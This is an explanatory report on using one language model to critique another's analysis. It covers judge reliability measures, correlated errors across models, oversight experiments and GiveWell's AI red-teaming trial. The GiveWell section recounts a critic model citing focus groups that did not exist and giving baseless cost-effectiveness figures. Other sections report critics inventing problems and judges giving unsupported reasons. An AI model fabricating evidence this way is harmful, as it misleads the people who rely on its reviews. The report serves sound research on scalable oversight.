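# Using one language model to review another's written analysis, and how reliable AI critics are

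## How one model reviews another's analysis, and what "reliable" means

A language model is a program that generates text in response to written instructions (a prompt). People use products that run on language models, like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write analysis such as policy briefings, summaries of medical studies, and estimates of what a charity achieves per dollar. The longest of these texts are research reports, which an AI system writes by searching for documents and combining what it finds, a feature companies often sell as "deep research". The texts contain mistakes, and the people who commission them don't always have the time or knowledge to find them. People often give the text to another language model, ask what is wrong with it, and take the useful points back to the model that wrote it.

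The *writer model* produces the analysis, and the *critic model* looks for faults in it. They may come from different companies or be separate sessions of the same model. A *critique* is a written objection to a specific point in the analysis.

### One round of review

Suppose a city official asks a writer model whether the city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and gets ten pages in favour. The official pastes the draft into a chat with a critic model and asks for the most serious problems. The critic lists eight objections. One is that the draft compares purchase prices but leaves out the cost of new batteries in year eight. Another is that the estimate of fuel savings comes from a city with much cheaper electricity. A third is that the introduction should be longer. The official ignores the third, confirms the objections about batteries and electricity, and passes those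 on to the writer model, which revises the draft.

The official is the *relay*, the person who passes critiques between models and decides which to pass on. Software can also do this job, as in a Microsoft product where GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before delivery. When a person does it, they shape the result in several ways, some easy to overlook.

Small changes in the wording of a review request probably matter less than people fear. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers respond to the style of a paper's English. It re-ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 126 papers with three stripped-down versions of the reviewing prompt, and the findings held under all of them. The model had shown no preference between native-sounding and non-native versions of a paper, but when explicitly told to put substantial weight on style, it favoured the native-sounding ones by a factor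 of 4.3. The experiment compared scores, so it doesn't show whether the written objections are equally stable.

The relay also determines what the critic model gets to read. A critic model that sees only the draft can't check the sources and may not have the original question. If the relay pastes in the whole conversation, the critic model also reads the writer model's reasons for its choices and may adopt the same assumptions. In *CoWriter* (2026), a writing system made of several cooperating AI agents, the reviewer agent reads the current document and a statement of the writing goal, and can look up source passages to verify claims. It can't see the chat history, a restriction meant to keep its feedback independent of the process that produced the text.

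The author's name can also affect a model's review. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three recent models to rate the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10, changing only the file name, such as "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Chen". The average effects were small, around 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effects on a single text could be much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings of the same text differed by up to 0.85 points between two labels, nearly half the gap between its highest- and lowest-rated texts. The direction varied from text to text, and the models did not consistently favour their own family's name. A relay therefore cannot predict the direction of the effect and correct for it, but it can easily use a neutral file name.

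The person relaying the critique probably has the most influence when deciding which objections to drop. Someone who knows about buses can discard an objection that rests on a misreading, but someone who doesn't may keep an eloquent objection and drop the correct one. An official who already wants electric buses may find reasons to ignore the point about batteries. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a procedure in which the charity evaluator's own researchers sorted the critiques before anyone acted on them. Any reported success of AI criticism therefore depends partly on the person who sorted the objections.

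A correct critique can still lead to a bad revision. Annotators for *Seq@K* (2026), a test of how models respond to repeated feedback, found revisions that changed things nobody had questioned and left the fault in place. In one case, the feedback was that the answer should have declined an off-topic question, but five attempts in a row answered it anyway, changing little except which side job they recommended. Other revisions addressed all the feedback but failed because they broke something that had been right. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise first answers from other models, and on a task built on IMDb film ratings, nearly every pairing did more harm than good. Human revisers did no net harm, whatever the source of the answer. Rating films is very different from revising a transport report, but it would be wise for a relay to compare the new draft with the old one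 before discarding the old one.

### Scores, preferences and critiques

A reviewing model can return a critique, a score ("7 out of 10") or a preference (text A is better than text B). A model that scores or ranks texts is an *AI judge*, known in the research literature as "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The judge often works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with scoring rules. Scores and preferences are much easier to study than critiques, since a computer can compare thousands of them with a reference in seconds. The relay mostly needs critiques, and the evidence suggests that being good at one of these jobs does not necessarily make a model good at the others.

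A reviewing model's score can give little sign of errors that its written critique quotes. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered numbers in the prose of 60 scientific papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. When a paper had five wrong numbers, more than 90% of each model's reviews quoted at least one of them. A review can quote a wrong number without objecting to it, so this figure probably overstates how many errors the models caught. The scores hardly changed, and a single wrong number had almost no effect on them.

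Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Llama 4 Scout's and Qwen3's scores had no detectable correlation with the human reviewers' scores (−0.01 and 0.13), but their written reviews included 22% and 26% of the human concerns that counted as essential. GPT-5 did better on both measures, with a correlation of 0.62 and 46% of the essential concerns.

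An AI judge can pick the better answer but give a bad reason for it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI judges pairs of answers, with a deliberate error in one answer of each pair, and asked each judge to pick the better answer and explain why. On a set of hard items, among the cases where the judge picked correctly, the share of explanations that supported the choice ran from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are weak evidence for ranking the judges, because the interval around the 44% runs from 11% to 78% and the explanations were graded by another language model that was somewhat too strict. Still, a relay who trusts an explanation because the verdict was right will sometimes have the writer model fix the wrong thing.

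A judge's scores and preferences don't always agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers nearly equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When they had to choose, they still picked winners, and the winner often changed from one run to the next. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), by contrast, examines 3,662 pairs where the judge's scores tied although a reference standard preferred one answer. When asked to compare the two answers directly, the judge nearly always picked one, and it matched the reference 78.5% of the time. So a forced choice can recover a real difference that coarse scores hide, but it can also invent one, and a single verdict doesn't show which has happened.

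### What "reliable" can mean

When people call an AI critic reliable, they usually mean that it has *validity*, which means its output tracks what it is supposed to measure, here the quality of the analysis or the presence of real flaws. *Consistency* means that the same input gets the same result again, on a fresh run or after a change that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two texts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures consistency by treating repeated runs of one judge as if they were separate raters. Consistency is easy to test and tempting to report because it needs no correct answers, but it is a poor substitute for validity. A judge that always picks the text on the left will give the same result on every rerun, regardless of which text is better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges and found two that came close to this pattern.

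Critiques need their own measures. *Detection rate* is the share of the flaws in a text that the critic model reports. *Precision* is the share of its objections that are correct. Suppose the bus report has ten flaws, and six of the eight objections are correct, each about a different flaw. The detection rate is then 60% and the precision 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. Asking for forty objections will probably turn up more of the flaws, but the relay will also have to check many more incorrect objections to find them.

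Calculating a detection rate requires knowing every flaw in the text, which is nearly impossible with a real report. Experimenters get around this with a *planted flaw*, an error they insert themselves. Precision is also hard to measure, because researchers often compare a critic's objections with a list of known problems and count everything off the list as wrong. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which presents a system that extracts unstated limitations from scientific papers, examined 100 of the system's objections that did not match such a list. Only 13% were plainly incorrect. Another 40% were real limitations described in more detail than on the list, and 27% were plausible points missing from it. The researchers were judging their own system, so these figures are likely generous, but low precision can clearly result from an incomplete list.

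Where there is no list at all, researchers use *inter-rater agreement*, which is how closely independent raters agree when they judge the same items. The raters can be people, models or a mixture. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this is misleading when one verdict is very common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI judges that gave the same label, such as "safe", to most items, so their high raw agreement meant very little.

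*Kappa* is the usual correction. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose two judges read the same 100 reports. Each calls 90 of them sound and 10 flawed, and they agree on 84. If both had given verdicts at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on "sound" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the reports and on "flawed" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 82% in total. Their 84% agreement therefore gives a kappa of only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

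The judges agree that 82 reports are sound. At least one judge calls each of the other 18 flawed, but they agree on only 2 of those, and each judge flags 8 that the other passes. If each judge had called half the reports flawed, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

Some researchers criticize kappa because a few disagreements can lower it sharply when most verdicts are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of scientists rate 908 criticisms of research papers. The scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.82 on the same ratings. For the two judges above, AC1 is about 0.80 and kappa is 0.11. No single statistic is enough to establish how well raters agree, and kappas from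 different sets of texts are hard to compare when the mix of verdicts differs.

### Why analysis is hard to grade

Unlike an arithmetic test, the bus report has only a partial answer key. Someone can look up the price of a bus, but whether the report chose a sensible time horizon or left out something that would change the decision is a matter of judgement. Critiques of the report have no complete answer key either. Fichtl and colleagues point out that no single correct review of a manuscript exists, and that competent reviewers may emphasise quite different problems.

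When there is no answer key, researchers can use a panel of experts instead, but experts disagree. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues mostly agreed on whether a criticism was correct, but they agreed only 59.9% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or unimportant. The same paper describes two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same submissions in 2014 and 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. When experts disagree this much, a judge's measured agreement with them depends heavily on how researchers count it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical uses, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

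Good prose makes reviewing analysis harder, because language models write smoothly whether or not the argument holds up, and readers take smooth writing as a sign of careful thought. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. With retrieved documents to draw on, GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy, but when the models had to write judgments, the accuracy of their legal reasoning fell below 40%. The longest answer, more than 3,500 words from Claude 4 Sonnet, was full of contradictions and invented legal provisions. Another model also graded the exam, and its grades differed substantially from the human ones. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones are much stronger, but tone can still sway them. In *Style over Substance?*, rewriting a paper to sound confident or hesitant had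 a large effect on its score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model.

Six kinds of evidence help show how far to trust an AI critic. People who carry critiques between models report what was useful in practice, usually without a comparison group. Planting flaws gives clear detection rates, but only for the kinds of error that experimenters think to plant. Experiments on bias and consistency can reveal that a judge is unreliable, but a judge can pass them and still be wrong. Studies of agreement with experts come closer to measuring validity on open questions, though they are limited by disagreement among the experts. Comparisons with human reviewers test AI critics against the realistic alternative, and observing systems in use shows what authors do with the criticism.

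## Why a second model might catch what the first missed

The case for asking a second model to review a report is that finding a flaw is easier than writing a report without flaws, and that the second model makes somewhat different mistakes from the first. Decent evidence supports both ideas, but they hold much better for some flaws and some pairs of models than for others.

### Is checking easier than producing?

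In computer science, some problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once can take an enormous amount of searching, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes language models that learned to check such routes accurately without being able to produce them.

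There is a similar gap between recalling a fact and recognising it, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. A critic model may recognise a wrong date in a draft even if it could not have supplied the right one unprompted. This helps less with omissions, because nothing in the bus report would remind a critic model of the battery replacements that the writer model left out. The critic model would have to think of them unprompted, as the writer model had to.

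A review works only if checking is easier than writing, both when the critic model looks for a flaw and when the relay judges the objection. If the critic model objects that the bus report gives a price of $400,000 where its source gives $550,000, the relay can settle that in a minute. If the objection is that battery prices will fall more slowly than the report assumes, the relay needs a forecast of the battery market, which is the kind of thing they wanted the report for. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that judging an answer about how to solve climate change can require answers to complex economic questions, which can in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

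People seem to find judging a critique easier than reviewing from scratch, but that doesn't mean they judge it well. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission based on an AI critique, and all four found this easier than a conventional review. They gave the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because they had all read the same list of problems.

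*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. In one, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. In the other, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong, so a reviewer who looks for evidence that a report is right will probably find some.

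### The 2022 experiment on summaries

Before ChatGPT's release, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment on AI critiques. They trained a language model to write short summaries that answered a question about a passage, for example where a story is set, and to criticise such summaries. They asked paid annotators to list as many faults as they could in each summary. Some annotators worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

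The summaries were written by the model itself, by people doing their best, and by people who deliberately planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Overall, annotators who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults, without taking much longer.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which annotators found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
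| Objections to misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

People who see eight critiques might accept bad ones, so the share of valid objections is reassuring. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged which objections were valid, and they accepted nearly the same share whether or not the reviewers had seen critiques. The detection rate for planted flaws rose by two-thirds, though the paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%.

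Even with help, the annotators missed more than half of the planted flaws. Minor objections increased the most, though the annotators also found a greater number of serious faults. The task was also easy, taking a person about ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues warn that the gains might not carry over to harder work, and a ten-page transport report is certainly harder.

The same paper compares how well a model can produce answers, recognise their flaws and explain those flaws. The researchers chose between two of a model's answers to the same question using either the model's own estimate of whether each contained a flaw or its written critiques. For the critiques, a person first judged which were valid and how serious they were. Both methods usually did better than picking an answer at random, so the models could recognise and explain some flaws that they had failed to avoid.

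On summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers than its critiques did, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The models apparently detected problems they could not describe, though the estimates may instead have relied on clues such as the writing style of particular annotators. On addition problems and reading-comprehension quizzes, the critiques did better than the estimates, so the gap depends on the task. If a critic model rates a draft poorly but offers only weak objections, a relay shouldn't assume the draft is fine.

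Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but that they improved faster at criticising their own summaries. This is encouraging when the writer and critic are equally capable, but a mismatched pair may do worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four games in which oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger. It also notes that AI critics, including OpenAI's later CriticGPT for code, sometimes invent problems.

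Good critiques helped the larger models revise their own summaries. But generating eight revisions without any critique, and keeping the one the model rated best, may have worked better. Someone who wants a better draft but doesn't need to know what was wrong with the old one might get as much from asking for several new versions.

### Critiques of critiques

Someone relaying an objection they can't judge could ask another model to criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether the same is true of critiques of critiques.

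The first experiment used people in every role. The 32 participants, all graduates, worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. For each question, some participants answered directly, some answered after reading two earlier answers, and some also read two critiques of those answers. Over these three stages, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% on school maths, and from 49% to 58% to 61% on an English test.

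These gains look better than they are, because participants at the last stage could draw on four earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues compared them with a majority vote among second-stage participants that took about the same total effort. Reading critiques raised scores by 0 to 4 points over this vote, on tests where one question is worth 1.6 points. A further stage, which they tried on two of the tests, beat equal-effort votes by 2.6 and 3.9 points. These results are fairly weak support for the idea that each level of criticism is easier than the one below.

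The researchers then had two Qwen2.5 models write the answers and critiques, on harder questions where the models did better than the participants. The participants judged the models' work at different levels, with these accuracies:

| Test and model | Working alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
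| Maths, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Much of the improvement over working alone probably came from seeing the models' answers. In the last row, people's accuracy rose from 34% to 67%, but the model's own answers were already 66% correct. Across the four settings, people who judged answers were between 2 and 7 points more accurate than the answers they judged. Adding critiques helped in three of the four settings, but adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four. It may be worth asking for a second opinion on an important objection, but these results give little reason to add further rounds of critique.

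Models did worse than people at critiquing critiques. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues had several open models criticise their own answers and then their own critiques, which mostly failed to improve on the accuracy of the first answers. They also tested models of different sizes on maths problems. Having the writer model criticise itself first generally helped when the critic model was weaker than the writer, but tended to hinder when the critic was stronger. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

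### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose two critic models each miss 40% of the flaws in a report. If their misses are independent, they will both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the flaws. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the figure is higher. With p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses, the general formula is:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

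A correlation of 0 means that knowing which flaws one critic missed doesn't help predict which ones the other missed. If their miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same flaws. If each critic misses 40% of flaws and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of them. Adding the second critic therefore reduces the misses from 40% to 28%, half the improvement that an independent critic would bring.

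The formula also shows that a more accurate second critic can be as useful as one whose misses are less correlated with the first's. Suppose the first critic misses 40% of flaws. If the second misses 30% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair misses 23% of flaws. The pair also misses 23% if the second critic misses 40% and the correlation is 0.3.

This trade-off matters for the common advice to choose a critic model from a different company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply the formula to 15 downloadable models that each judged the same true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted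 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models made a big difference even though the choice of family hardly did. Following the advice probably shouldn't lead anyone to pick a weaker critic. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's text than when both judge a fixed list of claims.

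### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

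A model that checks another model's work can miss mistakes they share. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used language models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

Models from the same company overlapped more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion using 130 models and a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the pattern continues, a better critic model will find more flaws overall, but a growing share of the flaws it misses will be ones the writer model also missed.

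Researchers have found similar overlap on more specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that, of the documents at least one of two models mislabelled in a classification task, both mislabelled 52%. That figure would be about 13% if their errors were unrelated.

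*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from a different study. Some of the 0.77 would arise in any forecasting, because an outcome that nobody could have foreseen makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, the three models' forecasts were clearly far from independent.

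The overlap remains in more recent models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured average correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. On the harder test, models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.40, barely above the 0.38 for models from different families.

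Chen also tested 67 models on competition maths, and all of them failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. So a moderate difference between two critic models doesn't show that a large group of them will catch each other's misses. Seventeen problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key could explain a few of them.

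A serious objection to treating these results as evidence that models think alike is that models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the same kind of leaderboard data as Kim, Garg and colleagues, using a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. After accounting for difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

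However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a question will look hard if every model has the same blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed hardly correlated, but the estimated correlation rose as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain everything.

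Which explanation is right matters for what to try next, though it doesn't change how many flaws a given pair of critics misses. If a flaw is hard for everyone, a human expert may miss it too, and the relay may need better data or more time. But someone who knows about buses might see the flaw immediately if models miss it because they learned from similar text.

All of these studies use questions with definite answers, mostly short ones. When models look for a missing consideration in a long report, their errors may overlap more or less than they did in these studies. One result in Chen hints at more overlap. When the researcher removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, so that models had to write their own answers, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%.

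### Why more reviewers help less than expected

Correlation also limits what averaging can achieve. If n reviewers score a report and each pair of reviewers has a correlation of ρ, their average score carries as much information as the average of this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

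Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

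All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Agreement was still informative, since unanimous answers were correct 91% of the time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also treats agreement as useful but fallible evidence, and finds that confident errors recur across companies more often than chance would predict.

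Votes can also overrule a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. With written critiques, a relay can check an objection that only one critic raised and act on it, whereas a vote would discard it.

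### The cost of false alarms

Most claims in a decent report are correct, so even a fairly good critic produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a report's 1,000 claims are wrong, and a critic flags 60% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones. That gives 60 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only a quarter of its flags are right.

Precision falls further as the writer model improves. If only 2% of the claims are wrong, the same critic produces 12 correct flags and 196 false ones, so about 6% of its flags are right. A critic that was useful on last year's reports may mostly waste the relay's time on this year's.

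A second critic of the same quality gives the relay a choice between checking everything that either critic flags and checking only what both flag. The results for the original report, with 100 wrong claims, are:

| Claims the relay checks | Wrong claims found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one critic working alone | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Flagged by either, independent critics | 84 | 324 | 21% |
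| Flagged by either, correlation of 0.5 | 72 | 252 | 22% |
| Flagged by both, independent critics | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Flagged by both, correlation of 0.5 | 48 | 108 | 31% |

When two independent critics flag the same claim, it is wrong half the time. If their flags have a correlation of 0.5, on both sound and wrong claims, it is wrong less than a third of the time, so anyone who treats agreement as confirmation will change many sound claims. Checking everything that either critic flags finds the most errors, but with independent critics it adds 144 false alarms for 24 more wrong claims found, compared with using one critic. The extra checking could be well worth it if each check means looking up a price, but not if each means forecasting the battery market.

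## Reports from people who carry AI critiques back to the work

In January 2026, GiveWell published an unusually detailed account of what checking AI critiques involves. Its staff already "red team" some of their research, looking for ways it could be wrong, but they don't have time to do this for every grant. From May to September 2025, they tried giving part of the job to language models.

### How GiveWell ran its trial

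The researchers first asked a model to critique one of their published reports. The model often repeated concerns that the report already discussed, raised academic points that didn't affect the conclusion, or exaggerated speculative risks.

GiveWell then settled on a procedure with two AI steps. First, ChatGPT 5 Pro's Deep Research feature compiled a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature on a health programme. Second, a critic model read this overview alongside GiveWell's published report and internal documents, such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts. GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro as critics, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro's critiques the most consistently useful.

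GiveWell told the critic model to list 20 to 30 possible objections without filtering them. The model then had to check whether the report already addressed each one, estimate how much it would affect the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. The instructions also listed six categories to consider, including the quality of the evidence, implementation problems, and overlooked factors. To draw out less obvious objections, GiveWell added questions such as why someone from the target community would say the programme won't work.

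GiveWell says in a forum post about the trial that it arrived at this prompt by trial and error and doesn't know which parts help. The novelty check reduced repeated objections but didn't eliminate them.

Each report took about 75 minutes of human time. Gathering the material and running the prompt took 15 minutes, and grant staff spent about an hour reviewing the output. GiveWell's own researchers wrote the analysis under review, so the trial can't show what happens when a writer model and a critic model share blind spots.

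### What the critiques were worth

About 85% of the critiques were of no use. They misunderstood GiveWell's work or seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions. Some criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use. The write-up lists the issues that researchers in each area thought worth investigating, and whether they had considered them before:

| Grant area | Critiques generated | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
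|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine for children | at least 15, over three attempts | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

These add up to 17 issues worth investigating, of which only 6 were new to GiveWell, or about one per area. Its researchers already knew about the other 11 but hadn't mentioned them in the material they gave the critic model. GiveWell reasonably takes those 11 as evidence that a model can find real problems, and they would have been valuable to an organisation that had missed them.

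At 15 critiques per report, a 15% success rate gives 2.25 useful critiques, so 75 minutes of human time per report works out to about 33 minutes per useful critique. In December 2025, GiveWell's impression was that newer models had raised the rate to around 30%, which would reduce the time to about 17 minutes. That rate is a rough guess, not a second count, and GiveWell didn't consider the improvement large enough to change how its researchers work. If only new issues count, the six areas took about 75 minutes per issue.

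These figures count the time spent finding a possible fault, but not the time needed to confirm it. For example, one of the critic model's points was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and that none of the trials measuring chlorination's effect on deaths took place in a year of severe flooding. GiveWell listed this as worth considering but had not yet checked how many trials overlapped with floods. The 75 minutes also exclude the time spent developing the prompt. Even so, half an hour is little time to spend on a lead that might improve a grant worth millions of dollars. GiveWell plans to keep using the method selectively, though it doesn't expect major changes to its grants as a result.

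### Good objections with bad evidence

GiveWell funds dispensers that provide free chlorine for drinking water. The critic model objected that free dispensers might make local officials less inclined to invest in piped water, and cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. After probing further, researchers concluded that the focus groups didn't exist.

The concern was plausible, and GiveWell already had it on its list. If the dispensers delay piped water by even two years, the harm could be substantial, so GiveWell plans to ask officials and experts about it. Someone relaying the critique who found no trace of the focus groups and dropped the whole objection would have lost a reasonable point. Passing the objection on as written would have been worse, because the invented evidence might have ended up in the revised report.

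Some of the evidence the critic model cited was real. One of its objections, on syphilis, was that few male partners of infected women get treatment, and it cited studies in which fewer than 20% attended. GiveWell cites one from Kampala, Uganda, where 18.3% of partners received treatment. An untreated partner can reinfect the woman. In its model for a 2022 grant, GiveWell assumed that 32% of treated women would catch syphilis again before their next birth, and its researchers now think they may be underestimating reinfection.

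The critique of malnutrition treatment found a flaw in GiveWell's method, which was to estimate the effect of treatment by comparing children's measurements at the start and end of a programme. A child's measured weight varies with hydration, the time of day and weighing errors, and programmes admit children when their measurements are low. Some of those children will weigh more next time even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean.

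Suppose a child's weight is steady at 8.0 kg, but readings range from 7.7 to 8.3 kg. A programme that admits children who weigh less than 7.8 kg will admit this child only after an unusually low reading. If that reading was 7.7 kg, the next one will be 8.0 kg on average, so a before-and-after comparison will show a gain of 0.3 kg that the programme did not cause.

GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. However, its model also leaves out some benefits of the programmes, such as antibiotics, micronutrients and medical referrals, which lowers the estimate. The critique was correct, but GiveWell was still unsure whether its overall estimate was too high. The researchers are looking for other ways to estimate the effect.

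The critic model also included figures in its objections that had no solid basis, such as that a problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15–25%. GiveWell suspects this happened because the models couldn't work properly with its cost-effectiveness calculations, which span several spreadsheets. Someone relaying AI critiques should probably ignore such figures unless the critic model can show the calculation.

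When GiveWell's researchers requested heavy citations in the first output, the critiques got worse, presumably because the prompt contained too many instructions. Reading the objections first and asking for sources only for the credible ones worked better. The models were no help in filtering their own critiques, so the researchers had to do it.

In a reply to a reader, GiveWell describes the method as a kind of "SuperGoogle" that researches a topic and looks for differences between the literature and GiveWell's report. GiveWell found it most useful for topics like syphilis, which have a large literature that GiveWell hasn't yet studied closely. It found the method less useful for bed nets, which it knows well, and for malaria vaccines, which have less published research.

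That explanation makes sense, but the published lists only weakly support it. They include three issues worth investigating for syphilis and three for bed nets. Two of the syphilis issues were new, compared with one of the bed net issues. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

### Would a more elaborate system do better?

One reader of GiveWell's account thought the models were fine and the procedure was at fault. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026) argues that a single model can't handle all the material in a single pass, and presents a pipeline with six stages:

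1. One agent divides the research into narrow topics.
2. Other agents each investigate one topic, with a note on what GiveWell already adjusts for and what they shouldn't re-examine.
3. A separate agent checks every citation and factual claim.
4. Another runs code on GiveWell's actual spreadsheet to estimate how much an objection would change the result.
5. A pair of agents challenges the objections that remain.
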